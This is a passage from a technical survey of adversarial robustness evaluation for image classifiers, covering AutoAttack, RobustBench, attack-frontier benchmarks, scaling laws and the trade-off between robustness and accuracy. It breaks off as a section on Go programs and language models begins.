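Like the logit difference, the DLR loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. Its denominator makes it independent of the scale of the logits. If the correct label has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the DLR loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if the logits are 500, 300 and 100. The same scaling reduces the cross-entropy from 0.14 to a number so small that the computer stores it as zero.

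AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and runs APGD towards each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. Croce and Hein compared it with five restarts of the untargeted form on 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models. Accuracy was lower under the targeted form on 35 of them, by up to 12.5 points.

The third attack, Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, instead of the highest loss within a fixed perturbation limit. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as straight and projects the image onto it. It also moves back towards the original image during the search and keeps the smallest successful perturbation.

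The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes a randomly chosen square of pixels and keeps the change if the loss improves. It repeats this up to 5,000 times per image, with smaller and smaller squares.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein's results support combining them. On every deterministic model, the targeted DLR attack came within 12 percentage points of the best single attack. At worst, FAB fell short by 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and the cross-entropy version of APGD by 89.

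### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic models, using the developers' networks where available and retraining the rest from the developers' code. For 48 of the 49, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The median drop among the 46 models in the paper's main table was 3.9 points. The other model scored 0.03 points higher than in its original paper, where the developers had run a form of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

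The table below lists five of the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and their developers. Zhang and Xu had reported the highest figure of all the networks tested at that budget.

| Developers | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 26.9% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
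| Zhang and Wang | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 36.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has by far the lowest reported robustness of the five, but it beats three of the four newer networks when tested with AutoAttack.

Cross-entropy attacks work badly on those three networks, and on most of the models that lost heavily. In the paper's main table, 11 models fell by more than 10 points, and on eight of these the cross-entropy version of APGD left at least 10 points more accuracy than the DLR version. Of the other 35 models, only the network by Atzmon and colleagues had so large a gap, and its developers had already reported a realistic 43.2%. A researcher who tested only with cross-entropy would have had no warning. For example, one network by Pang and colleagues kept 89.5% accuracy under 100 steps of cross-entropy APGD but had 0.0% under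 the DLR attack.

Defences that add randomness to the network did worse as a group. All nine of Croce and Hein's results on such defences were lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points. Six of the nine concern one family of networks at two budgets, so they are not independent evidence. The models that held up best used variations of Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

### RobustBench

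In 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, with one fixed budget for each combination of norm and dataset. Because it tests every network the same way, researchers no longer have to compare figures that different groups obtained with different attacks.

To qualify for the leaderboard, a network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop. These conditions exclude the three kinds of defence in which Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients in 2018. If an adaptive attack lowers a listed network's robust accuracy further, the leaderboard can show the lower figure.

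The conditions cannot exclude every network with masked gradients. Xiao and colleagues built a classifier that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer and sets the rest to zero. It involves no randomness and no loop, and its gradients do not vanish, but they are unreliable for finding adversarial examples. FAB failed on every image that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy stayed at 79.3%. The DLR attack reduced accuracy to 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and all four attacks together to 18.5%. The original paper had reported 52.4%.

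AutoAttack needs changes before it can test a randomised network. Croce and Hein average each gradient over several runs and accept a change in Square Attack only if it helps on average over 20 runs. They leave out FAB because it returns images right at the decision boundary, where a slight random variation can restore the correct label.

Designers can also overfit to a fixed public test. Someone who tries many variants of a defence and keeps the one with the best AutoAttack score may be selecting a network on which its four attacks happen to fail, as Papernot and colleagues did when they selected a temperature of 100. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

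### Reduced versions of AutoAttack

AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, especially on robust networks, where most images go through all four attacks. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, three adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and the masked network of Xiao and colleagues. The table shows the attack success rate at 8/255 as they added the attacks one by one. XCiT is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. The last column gives the average number of queries (forward or backward passes) per image on the first network.

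| Attacks | WideResNet | ResNet-18 | XCiT | Masked network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% | 196 |
| Plus APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% | 1,440 |
| Plus FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% | 3,290 |
| Plus Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% | 6,683 |

FAB and Square Attack broke at most one more image in a thousand on the three robust networks, although they took nearly four-fifths of the queries on the WideResNet. Square Attack broke almost another 10% of the images on the masked network. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two versions of APGD on ordinary robust networks, and running the full set when there is reason to suspect masking. But an evaluator may not suspect masking, and the results of the two APGD attacks alone would not have shown how many adversarial examples they had missed.

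Some papers cut the tests further. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces the last layer of adversarially trained networks with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. The network computes these typical examples partly from the other images in the same batch. Wang reports that this raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.6 to 5.6 points, but he omitted FAB, ran APGD for 40 steps instead of 100 and used a quarter of the CIFAR test images.

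Testing 2,500 images instead of 10,000 adds a sampling error of about 0.8 points at an accuracy near 70%. This error can raise or lower the measured accuracy, and it partly cancels out when two networks are tested on the same images. Omitting FAB probably makes little difference on ordinary robust networks, as Melis and colleagues found. But it would have mattered on another network by Wang and Zhang. When Croce and Hein tested that network, FAB reduced its accuracy to 31.2%, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to 33.6%.

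Cutting APGD to 40 steps ends the search early and also leaves it less time to explore with large steps. APGD spaces its checks according to the total number of steps, so a 40-step run makes its first check after nine steps instead of 22. Any images it misses as a result make the network look more robust.

Wang estimates that the reduced test gives scores about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's, and argues that this does not affect the comparisons because the same test was used on every network. But only the original networks have RobustBench scores for comparison. The error could be much larger for the modified networks because, as Wang acknowledges, the new layer obstructs gradients. The same attack can miss far more adversarial examples in one network than in another, as with models M and N.

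An earlier version of the layer, which relied only on examples computed from the batch, had seemed robust, but attacks on the original classifier easily broke it. For the final version, Wang attacked both the original classifier and a smoothed copy of the new layer, tested the resulting images on the real network, and also ran Square Attack directly on that network.

Wang defines the final score as the lowest accuracy under any one of these attacks. Taken literally, this is more lenient than AutoAttack's rule, which counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Xiao and colleagues' network had a lowest accuracy of 20.4% under a single attack, but it classified 18.5% of the images correctly under all four. A gain of about two points could therefore disappear under the stricter rule.

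### Measuring how close an attack comes to the best

AutoAttack's results do not show how many adversarial examples it missed. AttackBench, a benchmark that Cinà and colleagues published in 2024, partly addresses this by comparing each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. For each image, the best result is the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in the pool found. The robustness curve drawn from these perturbation sizes is called the attack frontier.

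As Scionis and colleagues set out the method, an attack's score is

(C·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (C·ε₀ − area under the frontier)

where C is the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose the shortest known perturbations for five images are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Then C is 0.8, ε₀ is 0.06 and the area under the frontier is the average distance, 0.026. An attack that finds 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06 has an area of 0.030 and scores 0.018/0.022, or 82%. An attack that never succeeds scores zero.

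An attack can be close to the frontier on one network and far from it on another, so AttackBench averages the scores over a set of networks. Different settings of the same attack can also produce different distances for the same image.

AttackBench scores each attack separately. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues instead looked for the best combination of attacks for a given amount of computation. Their pool contains seven attacks that minimise the size of the perturbation, each for one or more of four norms: ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) and ℓ0 (the number of changed pixels). One of the seven is a new version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after a failure. A single run may use up to 1,000 queries, and most of the attacks can also restart from five random points. All seven can target each of the nine most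 likely wrong labels.

Trying every combination of attacks would take too long, so Scionis and colleagues built theirs greedily, starting with no attacks and repeatedly adding whichever block of queries raised the average score the most per query. They recorded the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination contains the smaller ones, so an evaluator can begin with 4,000 queries and continue later.

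The combinations were chosen using 17 robust networks and tested on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. The average scores on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the combinations were not overfitted to the first group.

### AutoAttack against the frontier

The next table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out networks. The last column gives the difference in robust accuracy at the usual budget. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

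| Norm | AutoAttack, average score | Combination, average score | At least as good over the whole curve | At least as good at the usual budget | Average accuracy relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

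AutoAttack tests only one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. At the usual budget, where the comparison avoids this problem, AutoAttack was slightly stronger in ℓ∞, the norm that most researchers use. It also needed fewer queries, averaging 192 to 6,691 per image depending on the network.

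The new combinations are clearly better than AutoAttack in ℓ2. With only 4,000 queries, they matched or beat AutoAttack at its usual budget on all 13 networks. At 12,000 queries, the improvement was at most 1.5 points on the held-out CIFAR-10 networks but larger on some ImageNet networks. On one ImageNet network, measured robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated its ℓ2 robustness by nearly a third.

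### Rankings that depend on the budget

Across ten AutoAttack budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 rankings. In the ℓ∞ rankings, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. A leaderboard that uses a single budget does not show these changes in rank.

Some change in the ranking is expected, because at a budget close to zero networks rank by clean accuracy. In ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose curves crossed beyond the usual budget, so most of the reordering in that norm probably happens at smaller budgets. RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking may therefore still be a fair guide to robustness against attackers who can make larger changes than it allows.

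A proposed alternative ranks networks without depending on a chosen budget. For each image, it uses the largest minimal perturbation that any of the networks requires. These distances give the curve of an imaginary network that is as robust on each image as the most robust real network is on that image. Each real network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this curve. The highest-scoring CIFAR-10 network reached 87.7% in ℓ∞ but only 54.2% in ℓ2. Between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, the order stayed the same in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset and changed only slightly in the other two.

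The area still involves a choice, because it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the imaginary network fails on all images. Some of those budgets may be large enough to change what an image shows. Scionis and colleagues note that the area also does not show whether a network is robust to small changes or large ones, so they advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

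Both kinds of score depend on what is in the pool, so adding a network can change every other network's score, and adding an attack can lower the frontier. All seven attacks in the pool rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their method does not give faithful results for defences that obstruct gradients. They suggest adding gradient-free attacks, which the method can accommodate because it needs only the distance found for each image. Without such attacks, a high score may mean little. For example, if the pool contained only the two versions of APGD, running both would score 100% on Xiao and colleagues' masked network, even though Square Attack broke almost another tenth of the images.

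## How much robustness image classifiers have gained, 2018 to 2026

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, rose from 44.0% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 to 73.7% in 2024. An ordinary network scores 0.0% on the same test. More than half of the rise came with extra training images and larger training runs, and the rest came from better training methods on the original images.

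### The record since 2017

The table lists the main steps. The first row comes from a late 2020 version of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The other figures come from *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against PGD | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.9% | 53.1% |
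| 2019 | Extra photographs without labels | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | The same, with patches swapped between images | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | Images from a better diffusion model | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | More generated images and a larger network | 93.7% | 73.7% |

In May 2026, the leaderboard's tables had no entries from after 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued 186 robust networks from RobustBench and also found none from after 2024 on CIFAR-10. The record may have stood for two years because nobody has beaten it, or because researchers have stopped submitting networks.

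One network scores higher than the record holder against AutoAttack alone. Bunzel lists 75.3% for this network, which has the record holder's architecture plus MeanSparse, an operation that developers add after training to suppress small variations in a network's internal values. RobustBench lists the same network at 73.1%, presumably because another attack found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. That is 0.6 points below the record holder. On a second architecture, RobustBench lists 68.9% with MeanSparse and 71.1% without it.

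*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest score for ImageNet at 4/255, 71.0%, but its network does not appear in RobustBench's tables, where the best network scores 59.7%.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12, a transformer | 73.8% | 47.6% |
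| 2023 | Swin-L, a larger transformer | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| 2024 | Swin-L with a different training method | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| 2024 | ViT-g, trained on web images (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

RobustBench tests ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, so the two Swin-L networks differ by only six images.

### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). Mądry and colleagues had trained only on attacked images. TRADES instead trains the network to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same output on the attacked one:

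J(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r))

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives to the labels. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two lists p and q are equal and grows as they become more different. The weight β sets how much a stable output matters compared with a correct answer on the clean image. With β = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training.

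Suppose a network gives a cat photograph a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and an attack changes these to 60% and 40%. A more cautious network gives the clean photograph 70% and 30%, and the attack again changes these to 60% and 40%.

| Network | Loss on the clean image | KL divergence | Total with β = 1 | Total with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
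| Cautious | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The confident network has the lower total loss when β = 1, but the cautious one does when β = 5. A larger β therefore usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The KL term also ignores the correct label, so it does not penalize a network that gives the same wrong answer before and after an attack.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

On the leaderboard, TRADES scores nine points higher than the 2017 network. Rice, Wong and Kolter gave a simpler explanation for much of the progress of those years in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). In ordinary training, a network's test accuracy usually improves or holds steady as training continues. They found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test images peaks soon after the first reduction of the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) and then declines,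 while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting.

Their remedy is early stopping, which means testing the network on attacked held-out images throughout training and keeping the version that does best. They wrote that this change alone let ordinary PGD training match the gains from nearly all the recent improvements in training algorithms.

Judging by AutoAttack scores, most of the nine-point gain in robust accuracy between the 2017 network and TRADES could come from the choice of when to stop training. A network trained against PGD with early stopping has a robust accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 53.1% for TRADES. It is twice as wide as the TRADES network, but extra width adds little without extra images. Doubling the width in the same way gained 0.7 points with a different training method.

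Some later changes to the algorithm do more than that. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. The method reached 56.2% with TRADES's architecture and no extra images, three points more than TRADES.

### More images, real and generated

Robust overfitting suggests that adversarial training lacks enough data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their simple model, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. One labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one can require a number of examples that grows roughly with √d. A classifier learned from few examples has a small error in each weight. These errors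 largely cancel out on clean inputs, but an attacker can make them add up.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues tested the idea on photographs in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They used an ordinary classifier to label half a million additional small photographs, then trained a robust network on these and the original 50,000. The network reached 59.5%.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they trained the same large architecture with and without extra photographs (*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, 2020). The table also includes two later networks of that architecture, both trained with images from diffusion models.

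| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| With extra photographs (2020) | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| With 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| With images from a better generator (2023) | 93.3% | 70.7% |

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained the 2021 network with images from a generator that had learned only from CIFAR-10's training images. The network therefore gained nine points of robust accuracy without any new photographs. The generator produces plausible variations of the training images, and these evidently help a robust classifier more than further passes over the same 50,000 images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) then gained almost five more points. The same method also raised a much smaller architecture from 63.4% to 67.3%,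 so the improvement did not depend on network size.

Larger networks help more when images are plentiful. Moving from the smaller of these two architectures to the larger added 3.1 points with extra photographs and 3.4 points with the better generated images. The earlier comparison, without extra images, gained only 0.7 points, but part of the difference is due to its smaller increase in network size.

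### Architecture and training on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the details of training have mattered as much as the choice of network. RobustBench lists two networks with the same medium-sized transformer design, Swin-B. The one from 2022 has a robust accuracy of 38.3%, and the one from 2023 has 56.2%. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that the training scheme and small changes in architecture both had a significant effect. The most notable change was replacing a transformer's first layer, which normally cuts the picture into patches, with a few convolutional layers. Their best medium-sized network, a modern convolutional design, scores 56.1%, about the same as the better Swin-B.

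*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives an example of the problem with one-step training. Adding a second step to the training attack raised the robust accuracy of the largest of its three transformers from 43.8% to 47.6%.

Wang and colleagues increased the amount of data far more. They trained their network on about five billion image samples, mostly from a web collection called DataComp-1B. To reduce computation, they used attacks of only two steps for most of training and shrank the images to 84 pixels a side, which is about a seventh of the pixels in a standard 224-by-224 image. They finished with a much shorter phase at full size. Their network scored 11 points above the best network on RobustBench, but it is also far larger than most of its competitors, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the extra data and how much from the network's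 size.

### How much of the gain comes from adversarial training

Record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 29.7 points between 2017 and 2024. The best 2020 result without extra images was 57.1%, 13.1 points above the 2017 record, and early stopping probably contributed the largest part of that gain. Training the same network on extra photographs added 8.7 points, and better generated images, longer training and a larger network added the remaining 7.8. About 56% of the total rise came with more data and scale.

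This division is rough because the contributions depend on each other. A larger network adds more robustness when there are more training images, and all the networks trained with extra data also used the better training methods of their time. Measuring the steps in a different order would give different shares.

Data and scale could not have produced the robustness by themselves. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, about 25 times the number in CIFAR-10's training set, has 0.0% robust accuracy at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. The 44.0% of 2017 came from adversarial training on 50,000 photographs. Since then, extra data and larger networks have mostly made adversarial training work better.

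### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this can go. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million generated images, using TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step attack. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

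N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (This β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the weight in TRADES.) As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving E. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generators that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

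According to the formula, both quantities should increase at about the same rate when the images are good. If the available computation grows tenfold, the network should have about 3.0 times as many parameters and train on 3.3 times as many images. By this measure, the record holder of 2023 was too large and had trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third of its size and reached 71.6%, about one point higher. Their largest network, trained on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images. RobustBench lists the same two figures.

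The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching the human level of about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extrapolates the fitted curve to almost a billion times more computation. A small error in the fit could change the estimate greatly.

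The ceiling is less sensitive, and two versions of the formula give similar values for E. But it applies to one training method and one family of networks, and a different method or architecture could have a higher ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to the loss on test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD, then converted the predicted losses to accuracies. This attack gives accuracies about a percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

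### Attacked images that no longer show their label

To find out where the ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The people averaged about 64% accuracy, and GPT-4 got 44%. Human accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions of the same images, so the attack had made the images harder for people too.

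Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it chose the correct label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. The other 61% showed no clear object.

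If people would classify all the other 7,371 test images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.5%. This is close to the networks' predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both numbers.

This comparison between people and networks is flawed because AutoAttack used the network's gradients to find the images. That made it a white-box attack on the network but a transfer attack on people, which gives a looser upper bound on their robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure does not measure how well people would do under a direct attack. An attack designed for human vision might leave people below 90%, and the close match with the ceiling may be a coincidence.

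*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect on a different network. Fort showed a lecture audience two images attacked within the 8/255 budget and gave them a short list of labels to choose from. Most saw a road in the image that originally showed a house, and a mountain in the one that originally showed the sea. Two chosen images show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

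These images make 100% robust accuracy a questionable target. The metric is based on the assumption that no change within the budget alters what the image shows. If a permitted change makes a picture of a horse look like a deer, a classifier that answers "deer" is right about the picture but is marked wrong. To score 100%, it would have to answer "horse" anyway, so past a certain level, a higher score could mean that a network ignores real evidence in the image.

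It's hard to say where that level lies. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, which would put the level near 93%, but that count comes from four classifiers and one attacked network. Attacks on a less robust network tend to leave images that people still recognise, so a different network would give a different set. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. This favours the network, because they looked for invalid images only among its failures. Invalid images are a reason to doubt the last ten points or so, and they account for just over a quarter of the present shortfall.

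In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. The network then learns from wrong labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2015 for the harm from large FGSM perturbations.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Bunzel compared the robust networks' clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. The table shows the average difference in percentage points, first from an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and then from the best ordinary network of any kind.

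| Dataset and norm | Networks | Matched architecture | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | −7.6 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | −3.5 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | −17.5 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

(CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.)

About half of the matches use a related architecture because no figure for the exact one was available. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the exact matches reduces the difference from 17.5 to 14.0 points. The averages also include many old networks. The record holder's 93.7% is only 1.1 points below the 94.8% of the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but that network is smaller and was trained without generated images, so the true loss of accuracy is probably larger. On ImageNet, the robust versions of three XCiT transformers were between 7.7 and 8.9 points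 less accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. They used an artificial dataset in which each label is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 90% of the time and is too large for the attacker to change. Another 1,000 weak features each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because when the label is +1 their total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 32. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can move that mean to −100, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong feature, so it is right only 90% of the time.

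The argument is correct for this dataset. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real image collections are different. In the collections they measured, images with different labels were more than twice the usual budget apart. A classifier could therefore give each image's label to every point within the budget of that image, and no point would need two labels. In principle, such a classifier could be both accurate and robust. They blamed the loss of accuracy on the training methods of the time.

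Their measurement covers only the images in the collection. Even when two photographs of different animals are far apart, a picture within 8/255 of one of them can look like the wrong animal, as with the invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the problem to the definition of robustness, which requires the output to stay constant throughout the budget even where the right answer changes.

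Clean accuracy and robust accuracy on the leaderboard both rose between 2017 and 2024, which is evidence against a fixed trade-off between them. Training the same network on additional photographs raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7. For a given network and dataset, however, developers can still trade one for the other. One entry combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.2% on clean images and 69.7% under attack. Its clean accuracy is higher than the record holder's, but its robust accuracy is four points lower.

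Adversarial training also takes much more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each training update take nine times as much. Their record network only sorts 32-by-32-pixel images into ten classes, yet training it took at least a fortieth of the computation they estimate for Llama 7B, a language model from 2023.

### Other norms and unforeseen changes

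A network trained for one norm may be much less robust in another. Wang and colleagues report 71.0% for their ImageNet network in ℓ∞ and 70.4% in ℓ2, but 46.7% in ℓ1. The drop also depends on the size of each budget, so it is not an exact measure of the difference between the norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points between norms over ten CIFAR-10 networks. That estimate needs checking, because the paper lists one of its networks at 64.6%, while RobustBench lists the same network at 60.7%. Scionis and colleagues note that the available benchmarks do not cover sparse changes, which alter a few pixels by a large amount.

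Adversarial training can make a network worse at handling natural changes to an image. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for the three adversarially trained ones. The usual explanation is that fog changes the broad patterns of light and dark in a picture, which adversarially trained networks depend on more than ordinary ones do because an attacker can easily disturb fine detail.

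Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. The ordinary network averages 73.5% accuracy over all the corruptions in the same benchmark, which include noise and blur. One network trained for ℓ∞ robustness averages 82.8%, and one trained by the same group for ℓ2 robustness averages 88.2%. The best result, 92.8%, comes from networks built to resist corruptions by methods other than adversarial training. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network in the list scores 36.1%, against 39.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its clean accuracy is also eight points lower.

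### Robustness without adversarial training

A few networks score well without training on adversarial examples. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) describes a method that trains only on clean images and penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels. Lyu and colleagues showed in 2015 that FGSM training roughly amounts to such a penalty. On ImageNet, the method gives a Swin-B transformer a robust accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 56.2% for the best adversarially trained version. Flattening gradients could also mask them, but the network meets RobustBench's conditions, and its score comes from the same test as the others. If the score holds up, most of the robustness on ImageNet depends on making the network's output change slowly around each image, and training on adversarial examples is one way to do this.

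The evidence for other methods is weaker. Wang also tried a simpler form of his distance-based last layer on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. The network then kept high accuracy at very small perturbation budgets where the original network failed. The test used only APGD, so it can't rule out masked gradients.

Fort's lecture images came from a defence he developed with Lakshminarayanan in 2024. The defence shows a network the same picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported that an adaptive attack reduced its robust accuracy almost to zero. Fort then found a mistake in their code. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the perturbation budget from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The perturbation could therefore grow by 8/255 per round, up to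 160/255, which is enough to turn any picture grey. Two of the four researchers acknowledged the error, which had made the defence look less robust than it was.

Correcting the mistake does not show that the defence works. With the perturbation budget enforced, Fort measured just over 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, using a stronger version of the network than the attackers had. He calls the figure preliminary, and a better attack could lower it. The best adversarially trained network scores 42.7% on the same dataset.

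Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network has the highest reported figure of this kind on CIFAR-10, 76.6%, nearly three points above the record. RobustBench's rules exclude the network because it starts in random states, so the figure comes from its developers' own tests.

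## Adversarial training of Go programs and language models, from 2022

The image classifiers on the leaderboards resist changes of a stated size, such as 8/255 per pixel value. No such limit exists for Go programs, whose opponents may play any legal move, or for language models, whose users may type any text. Since 2022, researchers have tried adversarial training on both. It has usually stopped the attacks used in training but not newly designed ones.

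### Attacks without a perturbation budget

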